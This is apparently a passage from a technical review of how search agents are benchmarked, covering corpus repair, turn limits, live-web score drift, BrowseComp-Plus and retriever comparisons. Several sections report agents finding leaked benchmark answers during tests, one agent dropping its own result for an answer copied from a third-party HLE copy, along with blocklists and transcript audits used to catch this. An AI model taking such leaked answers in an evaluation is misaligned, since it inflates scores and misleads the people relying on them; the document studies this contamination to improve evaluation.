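The test corpus has a larger effect, though the paper emphasizes it less. Each of the eight models scores about 7 to 10 points higher when it searches Wiki-fixed instead of Wiki-18, with no change to its weights. Most of this gain comes from 2Wiki, where the Search-R1 model trained on Wiki-fixed goes from 46.0 to 70.6. The same model gains less than 3 points on PopQA, whose evidence was not part of the repair.

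The missing documents help explain the conflicting Search-R1 scores in other papers. Using the repaired corpus for both training and testing raises Search-R1's HotpotQA score from 44.6 to 57.9. If the effect is similar for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the corpus could account for about two thirds of the 20-point gap between this team's version and the original trained with GRPO.

The ranking changes as well. Search-R1 is first when both training and testing use Wiki-fixed, and third when both use Wiki-18. I would not read much into the Wiki-18 ranking, because all four methods are within 1.1 points of one another. The gap between the best and worst methods grows to 4.9 points with Wiki-fixed, so missing evidence may hide real differences between methods.

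That spread also weakens one of the paper's main claims, that repairing the corpus matters more than the choice of algorithm. The training gain exceeds 4.9 points for Search-R1 and IGPO but not for GiGPO or Tree-GRPO. The claim holds for all four algorithms only if the gain is compared with the 1.1-point spread on Wiki-18.

### Training without the affected questions

To check the cause, Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,321 questions from the training set and retrained all four methods on both corpora. When tested on Wiki-fixed, the two versions of each method differed by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. (For three of the methods, the two corpora's scores are swapped between the main text and the appendix, but the gap is the same size either way.) This is good evidence that the missing documents, rather than some other property of the new corpus, caused the original difference.

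After training on Wiki-18 with all 9,000 questions, Search-R1 scored 43.7 on Wiki-fixed. Removing the questions whose evidence was missing raised the score to about 46, while keeping them and supplying the evidence raised it to 49.5. Eliminating false rewards therefore recovers less than half of the gain, and the rest seems to come from having more questions on which searching can succeed. The smaller set also means fewer training steps, since each run goes through the questions once.

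Filtering the training questions is therefore a simple partial remedy for a team that has to keep Wiki-18. It removes the false rewards, but it also discards more than a third of the training questions and doesn't fix test questions whose evidence is missing.

### Rewards and command formats

Zhao and colleagues also varied the base model and the format it uses to search. In the Hermes format, the model writes a function call in JSON instead of putting Search-R1's tags around a query. All scores below come from models trained and tested on Wiki-fixed.

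| Base model | Format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Hermes | **49.5** | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hermes | **45.2** | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Search-R1 | 42.4 | **45.4** | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | **41.3** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Search-R1 | **45.5** | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

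The simplest reward, Search-R1's, scores highest in three of the five settings. Two of those leads are less than a point, so the result is better evidence that complicated rewards are unnecessary than that the simple one is superior. IGPO is the least reliable, with a range of almost 20 points. The authors suggest that a weak base model's probability for the right answer is too noisy to use as a reward.

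The paper concludes that a model does better with the format it learned in earlier training, which is Hermes for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This holds for six of the eight comparisons in the table. The exceptions are IGPO with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is 4 points better with the tags, and Tree-GRPO with Qwen3-8B, where the difference is negligible. Qwen2.5-7B-Base could not reliably write valid JSON, and its training with Hermes failed completely.

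But the two prompts differ in more than syntax. The Hermes tool accepts a list of queries in one call and lets the model set the number of documents to return, while the other prompt allows exactly one query per turn. A Hermes agent can therefore run more than four searches in four turns. These differences may account for some of the apparent effect of format.

Another test changed the batch size, the number of questions whose attempts the program collects before it updates the model. Increasing it from 32 to 64 lowered IGPO's score on Qwen3-8B from 49.1 to 44.1. The same change raised Search-R1's score on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the tag format, from 39.6 to 44.9, which would have put it first in that row of the table instead of third. These changes are as large as most of the gains from repairing the corpus.

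The study reports no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to batch size and how much to chance. Each run used 16 H200 GPUs, half of them to serve the corpus, for between 3 and 50 hours, so repeats would have taken a lot of compute. The gain from training on Wiki-fixed is more credible than any single ranking because all four methods show it when tested on that corpus. The effect of the test corpus is more certain still, because it is measured by testing the same weights on different corpora.

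Finally, the team tested whether training had improved the searches themselves. They collected the models' search histories on 2,000 new questions. At each step, they gave the history to the untrained model, asked it for the next query, and compared the evidence this query found with the evidence found by the trained model's query. Only GiGPO's model wrote better queries than the untrained one, with a recall of 49.6% against 40.0%. The Search-R1 model had lower recall than the untrained one, at 37.2% against 41.7%, though its searches returned fewer documents that it had already seen. A higher answer score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to write better queries.

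### Turn budgets

The number of search turns an agent may take can differ between training and testing. Zhao and colleagues tried limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 for both. For Search-R1 on Qwen3-8B, the average scores include these:

| Limit in training | Tested with 4 turns | Tested with 8 turns | Tested with 32 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 21.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| 32 | 22.1 | 39.1 | 43.3 |

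Giving an agent more turns than it had in training barely changes its score, but giving it fewer can lower the score sharply. The agent trained with eight turns loses more than half its score when the test allows four, because it learned to search about four times per question and often reaches the limit before it can answer. GiGPO searches less, and the limit has little effect on its score. A paper that reruns several agents with one shared limit may therefore put some of them at a disadvantage, even though the condition looks fair.

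Higher limits during training did not help here, and they hurt Search-R1. The authors attribute this to unstable training and note that these questions rarely need more than eight searches. The finding may not apply to harder questions or other agents. *SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested two small Qwen3.5 models on a newer copy of Wikipedia with a limit of 20 rounds. On MuSiQue, the models submitted an answer to only 68% and 73% of the questions, and many of the other attempts reached the limit.

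### Documents chosen to fit the questions

Wiki-fixed makes the questions answerable by adding documents that the benchmarks label as evidence, including evidence for the validation questions. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but it makes the corpus a less natural sample of Wikipedia. If a group of related articles was missing, the repair restores only the ones that a question needs and omits related articles that might have misled the agent. The effect on difficulty is probably modest because the corpus still contains all 21 million original passages. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues avoid this selection by using a collection of web text that was not assembled around any benchmark.

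The added documents might also look different from the rest. A retriever could rank them higher if, for instance, they are whole paragraphs and the other passages are 100-word blocks. The published dataset, *wiki fixed*, lists each passage's id, title and text but does not mark which passages are new, so testing this would require comparing it with the original file.

The repair covers three datasets. Nobody has done the same check for Natural Questions, which the original Search-R1 also trained on, or for TriviaQA, PopQA and Bamboogle. Every run used a local corpus, so the results do not show how often missing evidence distorts training on the live web, where a page can be absent from search results for many other reasons.

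### Answers from a different date

A corpus can also contain the right article and still contradict the reference answer. One question in Natural Questions asks which NFL team quarterback Robert Griffin III plays for. The reference answer is "currently a free agent". Griffin had no team from March 2017 until April 2018, when he signed with the Baltimore Ravens, so the annotator presumably read a page from that period. Wiki-18 dates from December 2018 and lists his team as the Ravens.

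An agent that finds the passage and reads it correctly will answer "Baltimore Ravens" and get no credit. An LLM judge that follows the reference answer will also mark this wrong. Training on such a question penalises the model for answering from the passage and rewards it if it happens to recall the older fact. Adding documents can't fix this, since the corpus already contains the relevant one.

*Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) warned that using a single copy of Wikipedia for every dataset could make the evaluation inconsistent or even unfair, so it used a different copy for each. It gives the example of a SQuAD question about where Kenya ranks on a corruption index. The reference answer, "low", comes from a sentence that editors later rewrote to say that Kenya has "a high degree of corruption". An agent that copies the new wording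 fails an exact match, even though both wordings describe the same fact.

Wiki-fixed may add to the mixture of dates. If the team inserted HotpotQA's own evidence paragraphs, the corpus contains text from both October 2017 and December 2018, which could give conflicting facts about the same person.

Moving to a newer Wikipedia also has a drawback. *Atlas* (2022), a language model with a built-in retriever, did best on Natural Questions with the December 2018 copy, which is close to when the questions were collected. Griffin left the Ravens in January 2021, so a current copy would contradict both the reference answer and Wiki-18.

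Xiong and Zhang nevertheless chose the Wikipedia of 1 June 2026 for their environment. It has 7,189,602 articles with their tables, split into about 10.8 million chunks that follow the section structure and are longer than the earlier 100-word passages. They specify the processing, search tools and limits in unusual detail, so their setup is much easier to reproduce than most. But they test it on older datasets, including HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, and do not report how many of the labelled evidence documents are still in the new copy or how many reference answers are out of date.

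## BrowseComp on the live web: changing pages and leaked answers

A live search engine avoids the main problems of Wiki-18 because it covers far more than one old copy of Wikipedia and includes recent events. But unlike a fixed corpus, it changes between tests.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is the usual example. It has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check, and it comes with no documents to search. One question, which Chen and colleagues reprint, asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. Each of these clues makes a poor search query, but anyone with a candidate title can look up its authors in a few minutes.

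The tester chooses the harness and the search service. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes the official scoring method, in which the agent gives an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, and GPT-4o compares the answer with the reference. The paper also cites a score of up to 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, which collects figures that laboratories report, lists more recent scores of 86.3% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 85.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

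The same two models scored only 62.4% and 67.0% on BrowseComp when *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) ran them in a shared harness with a commercial search service. Moonshot's figure comes from a swarm of agents. The shared harness allowed 250 steps and a context of 256,000 tokens, and did not summarise earlier text. The dates and search services may also have differed. Published BrowseComp scores for the same model can therefore differ by 20 points even without drift.

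### Why scores drift

A live score can change even when the agent, harness and settings stay the same, because pages change, search rankings change and answers leak. For example, if a university in West Bengal takes down its old staff pages, an agent may no longer be able to confirm one of the clues above. Lost pages mostly lower scores, leaked answers raise them, and new rankings can do either. These effects can cancel out, so a stable score does not prove that conditions stayed the same.

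Chen and colleagues name all three causes but do not measure how much changing pages or rankings contribute. They report that GPT-5 scores 59.9% when it searches the live web through the Google Search API, compared with 26.2% without search. On BrowseComp-Plus, their fixed-corpus version of the benchmark, it scores 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with a strong dense retriever, so the live score falls between those two. A single live run cannot show whether scores drift over time. Even if GPT-5 scored 64% with the same settings a year later, nobody could tell from the two scores what had caused the rise.

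Saved search logs would help identify why a score changed. A tester could resend the old queries and compare the returned URLs to detect changes in the search service. Downloading the old URLs again would show which pages had changed, and searching the retrieved text for the test questions would expose leaks. These checks would not show exactly how much each cause contributed, because an agent that gets different results also writes different queries afterwards.

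### Answers on Hugging Face

Leaked answers are the best-studied cause. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) is named for cases in which an agent's search returns material derived from the test itself. The model can then copy the answer during the test, even if it never saw it in training.

Three of Perplexity's search agents attempted questions from three benchmarks in May and June 2025: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that each agent attempted four times. The test did not include BrowseComp. A short program checked the address of every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if an address contained both "huggingface", for the site where researchers share models and datasets, and a name for the benchmark, such as "gpqa".

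| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

The paper's headline figure of about 3% fits HLE well but is too high for SimpleQA. The check is also crude. For HLE, it looks for the letters "hle" in addresses, which also occur in "athlete". The check does not convert addresses to lower case, so it would miss a copy named "SimpleQA" unless an earlier step did this. An address also doesn't show that the agent saw the answer, although the logs confirm that it did in some cases. In one, Sonar Deep Research abandoned its own result for the answer in a third party's copy of HLE.

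On HLE, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research was over 20 points more accurate. Because the flagged questions might just be easier, the team blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points rather than a relative drop of 15%, the effect on the full HLE score is only about half a point, because so few questions were flagged.

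Other websites can leak answers too. To check for such leaks, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that newer pages help, perhaps because some discuss or copy the questions. But the filter also removes newer pages that are useful for legitimate reasons, and it relies on metadata dates, which can be missing. GPQA scores barely changed under any restriction, including no search.

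The search service strongly affects how often agents find leaked answers. In the same project, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. A change to one of those tools could therefore expose an agent to leaked answers even if the model stayed the same.

### When a leak changes the result

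In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between finding a suspicious web address, finding the question's text or source, and finding the question together with its answer. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and used another language model to decide whether a page revealed the answer. Checked against human labels on one dataset, this detector found 83% of the real cases and raised no false alarms.

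A suspicious address alone is a poor sign of cheating. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent scored 88.0% when such an address appeared and 92.8% when none did. Explicit answers had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. When it did, the share of correct provisional answers rose from 19% to 79% by the next turn. (Turns without a provisional answer count as wrong, which exaggerates the jump.)

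The paper reports that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 biomedical questions from HLE. This seems to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 for which no suspicious address appeared (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149. Even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong, they account for only two of the four points. The other two points may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the groups of questions.

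Frequent exposure also need not raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search, which left little to gain, and 99% with it. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources, visited no such pages for the same questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers, it did so for 78% of questions. Whether all of these cases count as leaks is debatable, since an agent that finds the right abstract has arguably done its job.

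### Blocklists and corrected scores

Anthropic has found leaked answers in its own BrowseComp runs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes corrections from March 2026, made after a better detection program flagged answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model and set-up | Before | After | Newly flagged | Treatment |
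| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | marked wrong |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | rerun, 8 still correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | marked wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | rerun, 5 still correct |

The reruns show that a model can often solve a question without the leak, so marking every flagged answer wrong is too strict, though leaving them all marked correct is too generous. If Anthropic had marked all 11 flagged multi-agent Opus answers wrong, the score would have fallen to 85.9% instead of 86.6%.

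All four corrections are under one point, so newly detected leaks account for little of these high scores. Corrections this small can still change a ranking, because Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are only 0.4 points apart on the leaderboard. A laboratory that corrects its scores may therefore fall below one that does not. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration for each model, so its other single-agent scores may still include leaked answers.

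Anthropic describes its safeguards most fully for HLE. A blocklist stops the agent from finding or opening certain pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads every transcript and flags possible leaks. People review the flagged cases, and confirmed leaks count as wrong answers. An improved program later found three more cases on HLE. For BrowseComp, Anthropic added the sources of the leaks to its blocklist before the reruns.

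Han and colleagues also recommend combining several protections, because each has gaps. Some dataset builders include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers keep the dataset out of training, but the team found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed. Restricting access to the original dataset doesn't help once someone has uploaded an open copy. The team suggests filtering sources, searching retrieved text for the exact questions, and having models or people audit the logs.

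They also want developers to publish complete search logs so that others can look for leaks. They acknowledge that published logs can spread the questions and answers further. Sharing logs with auditors on request would reduce this risk, though fewer people could then check the results. The team also asked for several HLE copies on Hugging Face to be removed or restricted. Removing or restricting them makes later tests cleaner, but nobody can then repeat the original experiment exactly.

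### LiveBrowseComp and prior knowledge

An agent can also get a BrowseComp question right because its model can already answer it without searching, and the agent uses search only to confirm the answer. A blocklist can't prevent this. *LiveBrowseComp* investigates how common this is and offers newer questions as a remedy.

The paper first tests models on BrowseComp without tools, giving each four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 20.4%. This measure, pass@4, is more generous than average accuracy because one correct answer in four attempts is enough. Chen and colleagues suggest that high closed-book scores may also occur because some models saw BrowseComp itself in training.

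The team then stripped BrowseComp-Plus of every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Average pass@4 for six models was 26.1% without search and 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents. The team concludes that agents search mainly to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they can't confirm them.

The experiment gave models different instructions in the two conditions. The closed-book prompt told them to make their "best educated guess" and commit to it, while the default search prompt told them to gather evidence from several sources and warned against unsupported speculation. A model that followed these instructions would guess in the first condition and hold back in the second. It is also reasonable for a model to drop a hunch when a long search finds no support for it. A fairer test would include the best-guess instruction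 in both conditions.

Search logs provide more direct evidence. In more than half of all queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models in this test used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Still, a query based on the model's own idea can be good research, since a person would also test hypotheses on a question like the West Bengal one.

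LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The facts come from six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. Filters removed famous events and answers likely to change. Annotators then wrote the questions. Others checked the evidence, looked for alternative answers and discarded any question that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes. The answer itself can be old. For example, one question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of a related flaw in an email marketing tool.

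Every model scored below 2% on these questions without search. With search, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp in the same harness. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the individual scores give a drop of 14 to 36 points. People solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

The paper attributes the drop to the loss of prior knowledge. If that were the whole explanation, models that knew more BrowseComp answers should lose more. But MiniMax M2.5, which answered 44.5% of the questions closed-book, lost 32 points, and Kimi K2.5, which answered only 19.7%, lost nearly as much, at 30 points. Search tools may also be worse at finding very recent, obscure pages. The human comparison doesn't rule this out, because people may use different search engines and can operate pages that an agent's tools cannot read.

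The change in ranking is also less general than the paper suggests. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Recalculating the first figure from the published scores gives 0.77. DeepSeek v3.2 moved from last place to sixth, while most of the other models moved by no more than two places. Without DeepSeek v3.2, the correlation rises to 0.92, so BrowseComp predicts the order of the remaining ten models on recent questions quite well.

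Recent questions also lose their advantage over time. A model trained after LiveBrowseComp was built may already know the facts, and others can copy the dataset from Hugging Face. New questions would restore the advantage, but they require expensive human work, and each new set would be a different test.

### What live tests can show

The main argument for live testing is that it measures the products people use. Han and colleagues point out that people use search agents largely for current information and research. A test on a frozen corpus cannot measure whether an agent finds last week's news. Such a test also leaves out a product's own search engine, which may be one of its main strengths.

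Live tests are best for comparing whole systems on stated dates. Chen and colleagues accept this use even though they consider live search unsuitable for controlled experiments. For example, on another benchmark, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, collected reports from commercial agents through their official websites between 2 and 15 December 2025, with default settings. Readers can therefore date the tested version of each service to within two weeks.

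In a fair comparison of this kind, the systems should attempt the same questions at nearly the same time, with the same blocklist and scoring. The result supports a claim such as "product A answered more of these questions than product B in early December", but it does not show that A's underlying model is better at searching.

Default settings can also lower a product's score for reasons unrelated to search. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* found that Anthropic's and Google's research products lost points because they often wrote long reports where BrowseComp requires a short answer. Those lost points matter to someone who wants short answers, but they are little evidence of whether the products found the right information.

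Measuring progress over time requires retesting an old agent as a control. Suppose an agent with fixed weights scores 50% in March and 54% in June, and a new agent scores 58% in June. The new agent leads by 4 points rather than 8, because the old one gained 4 points from changed conditions or chance. This applies the SMART group's TREC method to a changing web. It works best with open-weight models, since a company can alter or withdraw a hosted model before the second test.

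## BrowseComp-Plus: the same questions over a fixed set of documents

BrowseComp-Plus keeps BrowseComp's questions but replaces the live web with a fixed corpus. Chen and colleagues released it in August 2025, and the final paper appeared at ACL in 2026. The benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 web pages, with labels for the pages that support each answer. Researchers can therefore compare two agents using the same documents and retriever, or two retrievers using the same agent.

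### Building the corpus

BrowseComp-Plus found supporting documents by giving OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and telling it to search the web for evidence. The model returned a table that listed a web address and the supporting text for each clue in the question. For the question about a publication with a co-author from West Bengal, the addresses led to the abstract of a paper on bread making, a staff page from an institute in West Bengal, and the profile of another co-author with a PhD.

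About a third of the questions dropped out along the way:

| Stage | Questions left | Reason for losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | |
| o3 proposes evidence | 1,142 | o3 declined to answer or broke the output format |
| A program downloads the pages | 1,005 | at least one address was invented or the download failed |
| People check the evidence | 830 | mostly evidence that annotators could not complete |

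Fourteen students from an information retrieval group marked the exact text that supported each clue and decided whether the clues together led to the answer. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They also labelled the gold documents, including pages that only imply the answer. For example, an author's list of seven publications counts as gold if the answer is "7".

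Annotation took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question. In a check of ten examples from each annotator, agreement was just over 80%, so some labels are probably wrong, although annotators who had made a mistake went back over their earlier work.

To add distracting pages, the team then had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, such as which publications mention cultural traditions, and downloaded up to 100 Google results for each query. The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of them gold, and 76 distractors. Across all questions, these make up at most 68,000 of the documents. The other 32,000 or so are presumably distractors for questions that were later dropped.

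### The default protocol

Each search returns five documents, each cut to its first 512 tokens. All agents get the same prompt except Search-R1, which keeps the one it was trained with. The shared prompt keeps BrowseComp's answer format and adds instructions to use the search tool and cite sources.

Chen and colleagues report accuracy (as judged by GPT-4.1), evidence recall, the average number of searches per question, and calibration error. Calibration error measures how far the agent's stated confidence is from its accuracy. If an agent is 90% confident in each answer in a group and 60% of them are right, its calibration error for that group is 30 percentage points.

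For 86.5% of the questions, at least one gold document contains the answer within its first 512 tokens. The 512-token cutoff hides the answer to the remaining questions, about 112.

### Agents crossed with retrievers

The main experiment runs ten agents with both BM25 and a dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. All scores in the table are percentages from the original paper, so they are 2025 baselines and do not show what current agents can do.

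| Agent | No search | BM25 | Dense | Gain from dense | Searches with dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 14.2 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 8.7 |
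| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 15.5 | 33.0 | 17.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Search-R1-32B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 6.5 | 1.7 |

Each column compares agents with the same retriever, and each row compares retrievers with the same agent. With all four combinations, a reader can split the 54.6-point gap between Opus 4 with BM25 and GPT-5 with the dense retriever in two ways:

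- Change the retriever first: 20.6 points from the retriever, then 34.0 from the agent.
- Change the agent first: 40.4 points from the agent, then 14.2 from the retriever.

The agent therefore accounts for 34 to 40 points and the retriever for 14 to 21. The split depends on the order because the two factors interact. If s(a, r) is the score of agent a with retriever r, the interaction is

[s(GPT-5, dense) − s(GPT-5, BM25)] − [s(Opus 4, dense) − s(Opus 4, BM25)] = 14.2 − 20.6 = −6.4

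An interaction of zero would mean that both agents gained equally from the better retriever, and then the order would not matter.

Changing the retriever can also change how the agents rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro is fourth of the ten agents with BM25 but eighth with the dense retriever. Giving every agent the same retriever makes a comparison fair in that respect, but the ranking may not hold with a different retriever.

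Accuracy also depends on the agent's reasoning effort. With the dense retriever, gpt-oss-120B scores 24.9% at low effort and 42.9% at high effort, while its searches rise from about 2 to 18 per question. This 18-point gain is larger than its gain from the better retriever. Search-R1 and Qwen3-32B make fewer than two searches per question, which probably explains much of their low accuracy and gives them few chances to benefit from better search results.

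With the dense retriever, Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B find similar shares of the evidence (50.8% and 52.6%), but gpt-oss-120B is almost 7 points more accurate. Most of that gap probably comes from how the models use the documents.

Researchers can also use the labels to test a retriever without an agent. Given the full question as its query, BM25 finds 4.7% of the evidence in its top 100 results, compared with 47.7% for the dense retriever. But GPT-5 reaches 61.7% recall with BM25 by making about 23 searches, which return at most about 116 documents. That is roughly as many documents as the single query returned, but GPT-5 writes much better queries. Retrieval scores on full questions are therefore poor predictors of how much evidence an agent will find.

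A better retriever can save money too. GPT-5's run cost about $400 with BM25 and $361 with the dense retriever, and Opus 4's cost $2,044 and $1,842. Reordering the results can improve accuracy further. When Qwen3-8B reranked the dense retriever's top 20 results, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 47.1%.

The retriever still matters for newer models. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed the official protocol and found that replacing BM25 with the dense retriever raised scores from 36.5% to 52.2% for GPT-5.4-nano, from 51.0% to 60.0% for Kimi K2.5, and from 61.9% to 68.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These gaps depend partly on how well the tester has set up BM25, which *Rethinking Agentic Search with Piika* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines.

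### Controls: no search, supplied evidence and full documents

Eight of the ten agents score below 8% without search, so they depend heavily on the corpus. GPT-5 and o3 are the exceptions, which complicates comparisons between agents even when they use the same retriever. GPT-5 leads gpt-oss-120B by 27 points with the dense retriever, but it also leads by 23 points without search. Much of the 27-point gap could therefore come from memory rather than better searching. It is unclear from the scores how much, because GPT-5 might have found some of the remembered answers by searching anyway.

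In the supplied-evidence test, the model receives all of a question's labelled evidence and does no searching. GPT-4.1 answers 93.5% of the questions correctly with this evidence, compared with 35.4% when it searches with the dense retriever. Annotators reviewed the remaining 6.5% and concluded that the documents support the answers. The August 2025 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues also reports 83.3% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 10.4% when it searches. For 50 questions, the evidence was too long for Qwen3-32B's context window.

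This is good evidence that the corpus contains what an agent needs, which is far from true of Wiki-18. It is weaker evidence about how much a better retriever would help, because the test removes the distractors and the 512-token limit as well as the need to search. The choice of documents may also reveal part of the answer, since a set of pages about the same obscure author is a strong hint.

Even with the right passage, a model may fail to correct an earlier mistake. In a study of 709 BrowseComp-Plus questions, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) replayed models' own wrong closed-book answers in the conversation, then gave them passages containing the correct answer. The accuracy of Nemotron, an open-weight model, fell by 16.1 points when its earlier answer was confident and by 32.9 points when the user insisted on the wrong answer. In a separate search experiment,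 Nemotron had the decisive passage in its context but used up its search budget without answering in 19 of 51 attempts.

The last control relaxes the 512-token limit by adding a tool that opens whole documents. With it, GPT-4.1 improves from 35.4% to 43.6% and opens 1.85 documents per question, while Qwen3-32B improves by only 1.3 points and opens 0.27 documents per question. The gain depends on the agent, because an agent has to recognise a promising preview before the tool can help.

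### The leaderboard since 2025

Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* collects newer results. Teams score their own runs and email in the result for each question. The leaderboard now prioritizes Qwen3-32B as the judge because GPT-4.1 may not remain available. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the original GPT-5 run scores 71.7% instead of 70.1%.

The table below shows the top five entries on 19 March 2026, from LightOn's *The Bloated Retriever Era Is Over* (2026), with the original GPT-5 run added for comparison. "Standard" means teams used the default search tool, and "custom" means they could build their own.

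| Agent | Retriever | Set-up | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Reason-ModernColBERT | custom | 87.6 | 81.6 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | openJiuwen-deepsearch | custom | 80.0 | 54.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 | Reason-ModernColBERT | standard | 79.5 | 83.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5 | Mixedbread Search | custom | 78.4 | 48.9 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5 | Mixedbread Search | standard | 74.1 | 80.3 | 21.2 |
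| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | standard | 71.7 | 79.0 | 21.7 |

LightOn, the company behind Reason-ModernColBERT, achieved the top score by adding only the tool for opening whole documents. Its retriever uses late interaction, which keeps a vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. The score for a passage is

s(q, p) = Σ_i max_j (h_i · v_j)

where h_i is the vector for token i of the query and v_j the vector for token j of the passage. Each query token thus counts only its best match in the passage. The model has 149 million parameters, about one fiftieth as many as Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

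Entries with the same labels can still have different scores. Tevatron's results file has two entries for gpt-oss-120B at high effort with the same dense retriever, one at 44.1% from August 2025 and one at 57.0% from December. The number of searches per question also rose, from 18 to 42. The set-up column is blank in both rows, so a reader cannot tell what changed.

*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score in recent papers, 94.9% with GPT-5.4. Its harness searches passages of up to 1,024 tokens, reranks them with Reason-ModernColBERT and shows the agent only the best-matching snippet from each. The agent can then request the surrounding text. The score is not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard, because the judge was GPT-5.5 and the tools were different.

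Vuong and colleagues also tested the effect of the harness. With the same passage index, the Tongyi DeepResearch model scored 65.7% in its own harness, 79.9% in a competitor's and 80.1% in CORE. The difference between the first two scores is as large as GPT-5's gain from a better retriever in the original experiment. A full comparison would therefore vary the harness as well as the agent and the retriever.

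Later papers have also changed the benchmark itself. *RIVO* (2026) adds newly verified evidence and distractors, expanding the corpus to 130,401 documents. *TreeFlex* (2026) trains on some of the questions and tests on 150. Scores reported on "BrowseComp-Plus" may therefore come from different corpora or sets of questions.

### Missing questions and labels

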